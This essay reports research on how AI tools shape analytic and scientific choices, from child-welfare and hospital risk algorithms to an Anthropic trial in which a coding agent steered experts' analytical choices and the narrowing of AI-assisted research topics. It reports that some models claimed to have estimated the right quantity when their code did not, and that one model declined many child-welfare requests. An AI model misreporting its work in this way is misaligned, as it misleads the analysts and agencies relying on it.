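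Removals within six months fell, and so did repeat referrals for all but the highest-risk group. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates narrowed by an estimated 32 percent, which was not statistically significant. A separate study of the county found a 46 percent reduction, and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado found a 50 percent reduction; both results were significant. Judging by the Oakland simulation, one would have expected wider gaps. This may be because screeners' unaided choices had been more unequal than the scores. The Stanford comparison spans the start of the pandemic and other changes in county policy, so it cannot isolate the tool's effect.

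Other places have expanded, dropped or replaced their tools. Defector reports that New York has gone from a single score in 2018 to six algorithms. According to *The Number that Knocks* (2026) by Project Milk Carton, an advocacy group critical of such tools, Illinois shut down a tool in 2017 after the tool gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury, yet missed some children who died. Oregon has also ended its tool. Los Angeles County abandoned an early pilot that produced 3,829 false alarms, but in late 2024 it announced that it would permanently adopt a different model. It reported that a trial of that model had improved child safety.

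The US government is now paying for more pilots. According to Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), a $6 million federal programme offers state, territorial and tribal agencies up to ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, with the first due around 30 September 2026. The programme's listed uses include decisions "during hotline intake" and "generating risk scores". Conservative Ladies of America's *When Algorithms Replace Parents*, an opinion piece opposed to the programme, quotes the government's announcement as promising to identify "low-risk families". A model trained on recorded outcomes may classify a family as low-risk because a caseworker once helped them, so an agency building such a model will need to know which families in its records received help.

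## Who chooses what is measured: a hospital algorithm and AI-assisted analysts

Before an agency can ask which families in its records received help, someone has to decide what the new model should predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, call this problem formulation, in which people turn a vague goal into a question they can answer with data. Data teams have long done this themselves, sometimes with bad results. Some analysts now work with AI agents, programs that write and run an analysis on request, and an agent may also suggest what to measure.

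### From a goal to a target variable

Suppose an employer wants to hire good sales staff. The employer may mostly want personable people, but nobody has measured that trait in past employees. The company does track sales, so the data team builds a model that predicts each applicant's sales figures. The question has become who will sell the most, and the team may never have discussed whether that is what the employer wanted.

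According to Passi and Barocas, the choice of target variable, the outcome a model predicts, can determine whether the model is fair. Two measures of success might serve a company equally well, yet one of them could lead it to hire far fewer women. Records may be less accurate for some groups, as arrest records often are. Some outcomes are also harder to predict for one group than for others, so the model makes more mistakes about that group.

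Passi and Barocas also describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol. A university could give one poor student a full scholarship of $20,000 a year. It could instead offer $5,000 a year to each of four richer students, who would pay the other $15,000 and together bring in $240,000 over four years. Even if the predictions are excellent, aid moves from poorer students to richer ones.

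Commentators disagreed about what had gone wrong. One thought that data mining itself pushes universities towards such questions. Another blamed the university's goal, since the same techniques could have found the most diverse class that would reach a certain graduation rate. Passi and Barocas think both accounts leave out the work in between, when staff decide what "student quality" means and how to weigh it against cost. They spent six months with a company's data science team working on car loans and found that people kept renegotiating the problem, rarely with explicit ethical aims. People also adjusted their goals to suit the data they had, so convenient data were changing people's questions well before AI agents could suggest any.

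### Health-care cost in place of health need

In the best-known case, people chose the target variable and outsiders later measured the effect. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that a large American hospital used to find patients for a care-management programme. Such programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3 percent for the programme, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for a place.

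The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost was a sensible choice in several ways, because insurers already record it for everyone, sicker people usually cost more, and health systems hope these programmes will prevent expensive emergencies.

But cost also depends on whether people get care. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to treatment. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. Yet at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had received equal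 scores, the proportion of patients above the threshold who were Black would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained new models on the same patients' data, changing only the target. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. The combined target reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84 percent.

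The hospital's doctors could correct the algorithm when they considered the patients it referred to them, but they made up for only a small part of the bias. Changing what the algorithm predicted would have removed much more. Even a doctor who notices that one patient is sicker than the score suggests cannot tell from her own patients that the score measures the wrong thing.

The corrected target, a count of recorded conditions, is still a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has few recorded conditions, and an AI scribe that searches charts for billable diagnoses could raise the count in clinics that use one. But the original target was a single, identifiable choice, so researchers could replace it and compare the results. When an analyst and an AI agent choose a measure partway through a long session, nobody else may know that they considered an alternative.

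### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe a randomised trial they ran at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out whether experts leave such choices to their agents. They recruited 61 people with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

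Participants analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that had offered some of its members an advisory programme. They had to assess whether the programme raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all the farms or end it. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that a gain had to reach 3 to 4 percent to be worthwhile.

Each analyst had to make four choices that could not be settled from the data. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists some of the options. Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. Analysts could compare changes in productivity over time between farms in and out of the programme (difference-in-differences), or compare productivity levels after adjusting for other differences between the farms. The estimate could cover every farm in the cooperative or only those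 in the programme. Analysts also had to decide how to weight the data.

The choice of measure alone could reverse the answer. Suppose farms in the programme spend 10 percent more on labour and fertiliser and harvest 6 percent more per hectare. The programme easily passes the threshold if productivity means yield per hectare, but yield per dollar spent has fallen by almost 4 percent. Both calculations are correct, but a cooperative worried about food supply would care more about yield per hectare, while a farmer in debt would care more about yield per dollar.

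For each of the four choices and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants didn't know this. The researchers instructed the agent to make an honest case without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The rate was 92 percent for the measure of productivity, 90 percent for weighting, 82 percent for the comparison method and 81 percent for which farms to include. Participants picked a given option 86 percent of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14 percent when it did not, so a different coin flip would have changed roughly seven in ten of these analytical choices.

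Some participants had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. They switched 60 percent of the time when the agent favoured the other option, and 6 percent when it favoured theirs. So indifference can't explain the whole result, although a stated preference may have been only a first guess.

### Whether the conclusions changed

The agent had less influence when it argued directly for a final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54 percent of participants recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured this, and 36 percent when it did not. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points in their main model, with a p-value of 0.069, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 7 percent of the time. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the p-value was 0.037 without adjustments for participants' characteristics,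 and that both values come from one-sided tests, which make a low p-value easier to reach. The direct effect is therefore uncertain, though a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

The agent's earlier advice probably had more effect on the conclusions. The researchers could correctly predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme knowing only which options the coin flips had selected in the four analytical choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result is easy to explain, because the four choices changed the estimated gain that participants compared with the threshold. An analyst could reject the agent's final recommendation because of her own numbers without noticing that its earlier advice had helped produce them.

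Afterwards, participants remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52 percent of those who answered the final questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as it influenced those who gave it more credit. When participants justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. They were not necessarily hiding anything, since people also reuse a colleague's good argument without naming the colleague. But a manager reading their reports would have seen little sign that the agent had shaped the analysis.

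The agents in the trial may have been more influential than ordinary ones, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect. An agent that set out the case for both options might influence people much less. The task took a median of 65 minutes and involved fictional farms. Anthropic was also studying its own product, though the result was not flattering.

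The 50 participants who used the agent finished faster than the eleven who did not, whose median time was 90 minutes. Three of the users made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the non-users. The non-users had less experience on average and had chosen to work without it, so we can't conclude from these figures that the agent helped. A manager would still find them encouraging, and could not tell from speed or error counts that a coin flip had settled most of the analytical choices.

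### Models that predict the wrong quantity

In everyday work, an agent's suggestions depend on the model's tendencies and on what the analyst tells it. Zhang and Coston tested how models handle decision dependency, the problem that a family's recorded outcome may be good because the family got help. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predictive models in three settings. In child welfare, the right target was the risk of another report if the county screened the family out. In health care, it was a patient's cost without a care-management programme, and in employment, it was a jobseeker's earnings without training.

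Each request described the task, explained the columns in the data and showed ten example rows. The researchers wrote seven versions with different amounts of guidance and sent each one 30 times for each dataset, which produced 9,240 responses. They used another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge the code without running it. In the main check for the newer models, its judgments about whether the code estimated the right quantity matched a human author's in 104 of 105 responses. The table gives the share of code that estimated the right quantity under three of the seven versions.

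| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes and how people will use the predictions | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Same plain description | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and procedure | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
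| Same exact instructions | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without guidance, the newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 child-welfare responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, and the other three newer models in 3 of 90 combined. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on the employment dataset because researchers have written so much about it, and the models may have seen some of that writing in training. If so, an agency whose records are unfamiliar to the models should expect results closer to those for child welfare.

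The low scores for health care may matter less than they seem. Fewer than 1 percent of the patients in those data had joined the programme, so a model trained on everyone would learn almost entirely from patients who had not, and its predictions would usually be nearly correct. The child-welfare records matched the screening rate in Allegheny County, where screeners investigate a much larger share of cases, so the error there could be large.

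Many of the newer models' responses mentioned the problem in the text but did not fix it in the code. Without guidance, this happened in 57 percent of child-welfare responses, 40 percent of health-care responses and 14 percent of employment responses. Of these, all 21 employment responses, 63 of the 86 child-welfare responses and only 25 of the 60 health-care responses included a warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without the intervention. Analysts who read the warning could ask for better code, but they would miss it if they went straight to the predictions.

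Other responses wrongly claimed to have estimated the right quantity. Among the older models, these misleading claims were more common when the request included a plain description of the setting (8.1 percent) than when it gave no guidance (3.8 percent). Perhaps those models repeated the correct terms from the description even when their code estimated something else. Among the newer models, the rate with the description was only 0.15 percent.

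When the request explicitly told the models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, nearly all the code did so. But the newer models named an assumption behind this method in only 21 percent of their suitable responses, and the older ones in 2.4 percent. An analyst could therefore get the code she asked for without being reminded to check whether the method suited her data.

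These results are fairly encouraging about the newer models, since a plain description of the setting was nearly always enough. But the analyst still has to know that past decisions matter before she can describe them. Zhang and Coston had no human participants, so their study can't show how many analysts would have included such a description or caught the mistake without it. The Anthropic trial can't show how often experts accept a wrong target from an agent, because all the options in it were defensible.

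The health-care test also repeated the older mistake. Its requests asked for a prediction of cost, which Zhang and Coston acknowledge is a poor proxy for health need. A model could therefore score perfectly and still reproduce the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Models do sometimes object to the task itself, as when one OpenAI model declined 43 of the child-welfare requests and raised ethical concerns. But the study did not test whether any model would object to the hospital's use of cost to measure need.

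### AI analysts that disagree

Even when people set the question, AI analysts can reach different answers. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate. The agents could clean the data, choose which variables to adjust for and pick a statistical method. Each then had to report whether its analysis as a whole supported the hypothesis. The researchers used four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family.

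According to Zhang and Coston's summary, the agents' estimates and conclusions diverged. Changing the model, or the kind of analyst it was prompted to be, changed how often the agents supported the hypothesis. This remained true among analyses that passed a check of their methods, so rejecting faulty work would not have removed the disagreement.

A prompt can also change the conclusion while the numbers stay almost the same. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that when the prompt gave agents a prior belief about the hypothesis, their estimates hardly moved but their verdicts changed dramatically. The paper attributes this to agents avoiding a commitment to a rule for what would count as support. With the changed prompt, 8 of 20 analysis plans contained such a rule, compared with 11 of 20 with the original prompt. Of the 12 runs without one, 10 concluded that the data supported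 the hypothesis. The drop from 11 to 8 could easily be chance, so the explanation is less certain than the change in verdicts. A reader could still guard against this influence by looking at the estimates and ignoring the verdict.

Human researchers disagree too. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) compares AI agents with the human teams in a study by George Borjas and Nate Breznau. The teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and those that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than those that opposed it. AI agents may be no less consistent than people.

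Disagreement among agents is also easier to discover. Organising dozens of human teams takes years, but an office could run thirty agents overnight and compare their answers. If yield per hectare supported the farming programme and yield per dollar did not, the comparison would show the cooperative that the choice of measure mattered. An analyst who runs one agent once may not learn that another run would have disagreed. Thirty agents could also overlook the same problem, as the unguided models did in Zhang and Coston's health-care test, and then their agreement would be misleading.

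### When both options are defensible

TecnoAndroid objects that following a sound, persuasive argument is different from giving up one's judgment, since every option in the Anthropic trial was defensible. The objection is reasonable, because a coin flip is enough to choose between two equally good methods. In ordinary work, an agent's suggestion might be better than a coin flip, because the agent can draw on a large literature about which methods suit which data.

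The objection is most convincing for technical choices, such as how to weight the data, when they barely affect the result. It is weaker for the choice of what to measure. Health-care cost was also a defensible measure, since it was well recorded, the algorithm predicted it accurately, and hospitals need to plan their spending. But it was a poor choice because the hospital wanted to know who was sick. A statistician may likewise find yield per hectare and yield per dollar equally defensible, but they favour different farmers. The cooperative should decide between them, and it can do so only if the analyst tells it there is a choice. She would owe it the same explanation if a human colleague had persuaded her.

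Deference can also hide disagreement when many people use the same agent. Analysts who choose for themselves will sometimes disagree, and readers who see two conflicting reports may ask why. In the trial, the coin flips spread the agents' preferences evenly between the options. If all 50 agents had favoured the same measure and participants had followed them at the average rate, about 43 of the 50 would have chosen it. A reader might take that agreement for independent confirmation. In a post about its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic similarly warns that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of society. This is more likely if many analysts use the same model and its preferences are consistent, but the disagreement that Bertran and colleagues found suggests that those preferences may not be very consistent.

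The objection also assumes that people would resist advice that wasn't defensible. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When participants saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions, they became much less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. Experts analysing data in their own field may well be more careful.

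Herdagdelen and colleagues do not establish whether the agent persuaded their participants or they simply deferred to it. A follow-up trial could ask each analyst to give the best argument for the option she rejected and to say what evidence would change her mind. If she could do both, the agent probably helped her think about the choice. If she could only repeat the agent's case, the cooperative would be relying on an expert who had never seriously considered the other measure.

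## AI tools and the choice of research topics

Scientists have more freedom to choose their questions than analysts, who are usually given theirs. But scientists tend to choose questions their instruments can answer, and those instruments now include AI tools. If scientists who use AI win more citations and promotions, others may move to topics that suit AI, and a field could stop studying a question even though nobody decided that it no longer mattered.

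### Forty-one million papers

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in 41.3 million papers from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods as well as use them. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covers 1980 to 2025.

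To identify papers that used AI, the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences. They trained one version to classify papers by title and another by abstract, then averaged the results. Experts labelled 1,320 papers without seeing BERT's classifications. The experts nearly always agreed with each other, and BERT scored 0.875 against their labels, where 1 is perfect. The papers it misclassified included a geology paper about "deep" uncertainty.

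BERT classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total, as "AI-augmented". The label is broad enough to include principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901 that was one of the most common methods in these papers before 2015. But it misses papers by scientists who asked a chatbot for a topic and did not mention it.

### Career rewards

Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had adopted AI with those who had not.

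| Scientists compared | Adopters' papers per year | Adopters' citations per year |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters and all non-adopters | 3.02 times more | 4.84 times more |
| Only those who published for at least ten consecutive years | 2.41 times more | 4.31 times more |
| Adopters from their third year and non-adopters with a similar start, in their tenth year | 9.61% more | 24.45% more |

The first row probably exaggerates the benefit of AI. If one AI paper makes someone an adopter, scientists who publish more are more likely to count as adopters. Even if AI papers were scattered at random, about 31 percent of scientists with 50 papers would have at least one, compared with 4 percent of those with five. The last row is a fairer comparison, and its gaps are far smaller. The scientists in that row may still have differed in funding or ambition, which could explain both their use of AI and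 their later success.

Junior scientists who used AI led their first project after an average of 7.33 years, 1.37 years sooner than others. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) studied 227 million works from 46 fields and also found that AI-based papers received more citations. They call this advantage "unwarranted", and in most fields journals retracted AI-based papers more often than other papers.

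Nobody has shown how much AI contributes to the career advantage, but the advantage may draw scientists to AI anyway. A doctoral student who sees that the people with AI papers get the jobs has a reason to write one, whether or not AI is the reason they were hired.

### What "knowledge extent" measures

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model called SPECTER 2.0, which turns each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Papers on similar subjects end up close together. They then calculated the "knowledge extent" of a group of papers:

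KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the group, so knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. For each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, calculated the knowledge extent of each sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. It was also smaller for AI papers in each of the six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields.

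This measure depends only on the farthest paper, so a single outlier can determine it. But AI papers were also less evenly distributed across topics when measured by entropy, which uses the whole sample. Castro-Torres and colleagues, who used a different method to identify AI-based research, also found it concentrated in fewer topics.

Hao and colleagues also examined how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other, as a share of the citations possible among them. This "follow-on engagement" was 22 percent lower when the earlier work was an AI paper. They describe the result as "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular paper and take little notice of each other.

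A more innocent explanation is that a malaria researcher and a plant biologist may both cite an AI tool for predicting protein structures but have no reason to cite each other. This fits the study's other finding that papers citing an AI paper cover a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than those citing an ordinary paper. The narrowing therefore does not come from individual AI papers leading to narrower research.

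### From plentiful data to popular topics

Suppose an ecologist wants to know why a forest is dying. She has 40 years of satellite images but soil samples from only 30 sites. An AI model can learn from the images, so she measures how fast the canopy is thinning and puts off studying whether fungi in the soil are the cause. She publishes quickly, other scientists cite her, and she gets her own laboratory. Her students learn the same methods and look for other forests with good images. After a decade, ecologists know much more about where forests are thinning but have learned very little about what causes it.

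Hao and colleagues propose a mechanism like this and have evidence for parts of it. AI use was more common in topics whose papers often used words such as "data" and "dataset" in their titles and abstracts. The correlation was 0.24 before 2015, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 afterwards. By contrast, AI use had almost no correlation with how often scientists had cited a topic's non-AI papers or with whether funders favoured AI work on it. The data measure may be partly circular, since AI papers often mention datasets.

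It is least certain whether scientists stop studying other questions. The study does not show people moving from data-poor topics to data-rich ones after they adopt AI. Plentiful data also cannot explain the whole gap, because AI papers covered a narrower range even among topics with similar scores for data. Papers that share a method may also share vocabulary, which would place them closer together even if they were about different things. Comparing papers that use another method, such as electron microscopy, with the rest of their field would show how much this matters.

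### Whether science as a whole has narrowed

Hao and colleagues state in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, repeats the claim in similar words. But Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, rather than science with AI and science without it. Science narrows only if AI papers replace papers on other subjects, and not if, for example, the ecologist's canopy papers are added to everyone else's research on fungi.

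Even then, the effect would have been tiny over this period. A rough estimate treats the 4.63 percent as an average difference and assumes that every AI paper replaced a typical other paper. AI papers were 0.75 percent of the total, so the average spread would have fallen by about 0.03 percent. If a third of all papers used AI, it would fall by about 1.5 percent.

Most of the period also came before people used language models, and about 88 percent of the papers date from before 2023. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in the 4.8 million papers published since, but they call that analysis preliminary.

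*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers whole disciplines instead. Using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, the researchers measured how much pairs of papers from the same year differed in their words and technical terms. In physics and mathematics, the average difference barely changed. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become more alike, especially after 2022, but largely because more of them included standard statements about licences and authors' contributions. When the researchers filtered out 105 such phrases, most of the increase in similarity disappeared.

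Computer science papers began to grow more alike by 2015, well before ChatGPT, though the trend seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to researchers converging on subjects such as deep learning. The clearest narrowing is in computer science, a field that Hao and colleagues left out and where AI is a research topic as well as a tool.

This is better evidence about science as a whole, but a small change would be easy to miss. Two random papers share so little vocabulary that the measure is always close to its maximum. Three years is also a short time for new tools to affect published research.

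Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reached a different result for medicine. They analysed 39 million papers in medicine and social science, and found that the range of medical topics grew after language models arrived and then shrank. They attribute this to the models, but they compared medicine before and after ChatGPT, and other things changed in those years, such as the surge of Covid-19 research receding.

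### Illusions of understanding

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) explains how a field could narrow without its scientists noticing. The argument has roughly five premises.

1. Scientists have limited time and worry about their own biases. AI tools appeal to them because the tools seem both fast and objective, whether for searching the literature, simulating data, analysing results or reviewing papers.
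2. No scientist can check everything, so they rely on sources they trust. People readily extend this trust to AI, especially when a task seems difficult and objective.
3. People easily mistake knowledge they can get from others, or from a machine, for their own understanding.
4. Research that AI makes cheaper will multiply, and so will the questions and methods that suit AI. Messeri and Crockett call the result a monoculture, like a field planted with a single crop.
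5. With so many new results appearing, scientists will come to believe that the hypotheses they can test with AI are all the hypotheses there are to test.

Messeri and Crockett conclude that science could enter a phase in which "we produce more but understand less". An ecologist would have what they call an illusion of exploratory breadth if she thought that hundreds of canopy studies had covered everything important about dying forests. She would have an illusion of explanatory depth if her model correctly predicted which trees would die and she therefore thought she knew why. They also describe an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists believe that an AI tool has no viewpoint, or includes everyone's, although it reflects the viewpoints of its training data and its makers.

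The evidence for these premises is uneven. Experiments support the claims about trust and borrowed knowledge, although many of the participants were students or members of the public. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, even though they were given no explanation. Methods have also changed research questions before. When social scientists began running more studies online, they asked people about themselves more and observed behaviour less, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

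There is no direct evidence for the last premise, and Hao and colleagues' results could hold without it. The ecologist may know that the fungi matter more but study the canopy because she needs a job. If so, warning her would not help, because she is under no illusion, but a grant for soil samples might. To learn whether scientists are under an illusion or responding to incentives, researchers could ask those in fields that use a lot of AI to name important questions it cannot help with. If the scientists could list them easily, the problem would lie mostly in their incentives.

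### Novel papers on similar topics

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They compared about 698,000 AI papers with 430,000 others, mostly from 2004 to 2024, and measured novelty in two ways. A paper counted as having an unusual combination of sources if it was in the top tenth of its field for citing journals that are rarely cited together. It counted as introducing a new idea if its title or abstract contained a phrase that had never appeared before and that a later paper reused. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely AI papers were to meet each test after adjustments for field, year and other differences.

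| Use of AI | Unusual combination of sources | New phrase that others reused |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | +16.1 | +5.0 |
| Applying an existing AI model | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Adapting a model to a problem in the field | +12.0 | +10.2 |
| Developing AI methods | +10.3 | +7.3 |

Ding and colleagues warn that much of the first column may be automatic, because the ecologist will cite journals on both forests and computer vision whatever she finds, and few other papers cite both. The second column is harder to dismiss because other researchers found the phrases useful, though some may be names for new models. The results suggest that scientists who adapt a model to their problem contribute more new concepts than those who use an existing model unchanged.

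The findings of Ding and colleagues are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Ding and colleagues compare each paper with the earlier literature, while Hao and colleagues measure how far apart AI papers are from one another. Suppose a hundred ecologists each use image recognition to study thinning canopies in a different forest. Each paper would combine two literatures in an unusual way, at least until the combination became common, but all hundred would be about the same topic, so the field could score higher on the first measure and lower on the second.

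Narrowing might eventually lead to more novel research. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that AI first makes ideas more alike, which makes them easier to combine. In one example, AI systems lead drug researchers towards familiar biological pathways but also give them a common way to describe molecules. A team working on Alzheimer's disease might then notice that one of its compounds resembles a cancer drug. Ghafouri predicts a U-shaped curve in which diversity falls and novelty later rises, but the rise occurs only if people select and rework what AI produces instead of accepting it. The paper offers no new data to test this theory. Falling diversity alone would not confirm it, because the theory predicts that fall whether or not a recovery follows.

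How capable the AI is may also matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. In these models, moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in familiar areas, so scientists do more incremental research. Once AI is capable enough, they turn to more novel questions. If Gans is right, a pattern from decades of older machine learning may be a poor guide to what scientists will study with today's systems.

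### Research ideas from language models

Language models can influence the choice of topics more directly, because scientists can ask them for ideas. In the main part of their study, Bao and colleagues gave 26 models the background and the unsolved problem from recent preprints, left out the preprints' own hypotheses, and asked the models to propose hypotheses. The researchers then invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate the proposals for their own papers, and 6,749 did.

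Models that answered at once tended to propose similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed more varied ones. Since most leading models now reason, this similarity may be less of a problem. But every model was less likely than the human authors to propose that something has no effect. Such hypotheses are useful because they can stop other scientists from spending years on a dead end.

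The scientists' own preferences could also narrow the range of ideas. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work, although they rated those ideas as less novel. An idea's chance of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty. A model that offered a wide range of ideas might therefore make little difference if scientists kept picking the safe ones.

In the 39 million papers, the share of abstracts that mentioned no null result had been falling, then rose after ChatGPT's release. This could have happened without scientists choosing different questions, because a language model asked to tighten an abstract could remove a sentence saying that something made no difference. Scientists who read only the abstract would then not learn that someone had tried it, and a model trained on abstracts would also lack that information.

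The papers scientists give a model also affect its ideas. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) found that ideas generated without any literature clustered, and that different sets of papers moved the ideas in different directions. Across groups of 20 ideas, the variety of the sources and the variety of the ideas had a correlation of 0.70. A scientist who knows this can supply papers from outside her usual reading when she wants an unfamiliar question.

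Grant funding could favor safer ideas before research begins. In a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues, cited by Ding and colleagues, proposals to the US National Institutes of Health written with AI help were more likely to win funding and tended to differ less from earlier research. Some of that similarity may be in the wording, since a language model can make an unusual project sound ordinary. If the projects themselves are more alike, the agency is funding a narrower set of questions, and applicants with unusual questions have a reason to replace them.

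## Chatbots that learn from the people they advise

A scientist who asks a chatbot for research ideas may also help train its successor. Companies train chatbots on text that people have written, then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. People repeat some of a chatbot's advice in their own writing, and that advice can influence which answers they later rate highly. If the company trains its next version on that writing and those ratings, the new version learns partly from opinions that the old one helped to form. This resembles performative prediction, except that people's beliefs change as well as their outcomes.

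Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs and keep them despite contrary evidence. They support the claim with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 gardeners want to know how many days a new variety of bean takes to sprout. Every week each gardener plants one bean and counts the days, and each count is off by a random amount. A gardener's private belief is the average of her own counts. The precision of that belief, a measure of how confident she can be, is proportional to the number of counts, so ten counts give ten times the precision of one.

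The gardeners don't talk to each other, but they all use the same chatbot. Each week, each gardener combines her private belief with the chatbot's last answer and reports the result to the chatbot. If her ten counts average 9 days, and she treats the chatbot's answer of 12 days as worth five more counts, she reports (10 × 9 + 5 × 12) / 15 = 10 days. The chatbot doesn't have access to the counts behind the 100 reports. It combines the reports into its next answer, which it gives to every gardener.

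Two trust weights determine how much of the other side's precision to count. λ1 is the weight of each gardener's report in the chatbot's next answer, and λ2 is the weight each gardener gives to the chatbot's answer. At a weight of 1, she considers the answer as reliable as it claims to be. At 0.05, she counts only 5 percent of its claimed precision. With N agents, including the chatbot, the model works like this:

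precision of a person's report = precision of her own counts + λ2 × precision of the chatbot's last answer

precision of the chatbot's answer = precision of its own evidence, if any + λ1 × (N − 1) × precision of a person's last report

At first this helps, because each gardener learns from the other 99. But the chatbot's answer also includes her own earlier counts, and she adds it to those counts as if it were independent, so her next report includes some of her evidence twice. The chatbot's next answer includes that report, and when everyone adds the answer to their own counts, they count the same beans again.

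### When the echo outgrows new evidence

Each time old evidence passes from the people to the chatbot and back, its precision is multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2. If this factor is below 1, the precision of the repeated evidence shrinks, new counts outweigh it, and beliefs converge on the truth. If the factor is above 1, that precision grows exponentially while new counts arrive at a steady rate, so people become ever more confident in whatever the first few weeks suggested. The table shows what happens to one unit of evidence when N = 101.

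| Both weights | (N − 1)λ1λ2 | Echo after 5 trips | Echo after 10 trips | Where beliefs settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | On the truth |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | On the truth, but with too much confidence |
| 0.15 | 2.25 | about 58 | about 3,300 | On a falsehood |

Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the probability that beliefs converge on the exact truth is zero. (The printed theorem refers to people's private averages, which always approach the truth, but the proof concerns the beliefs they report.)

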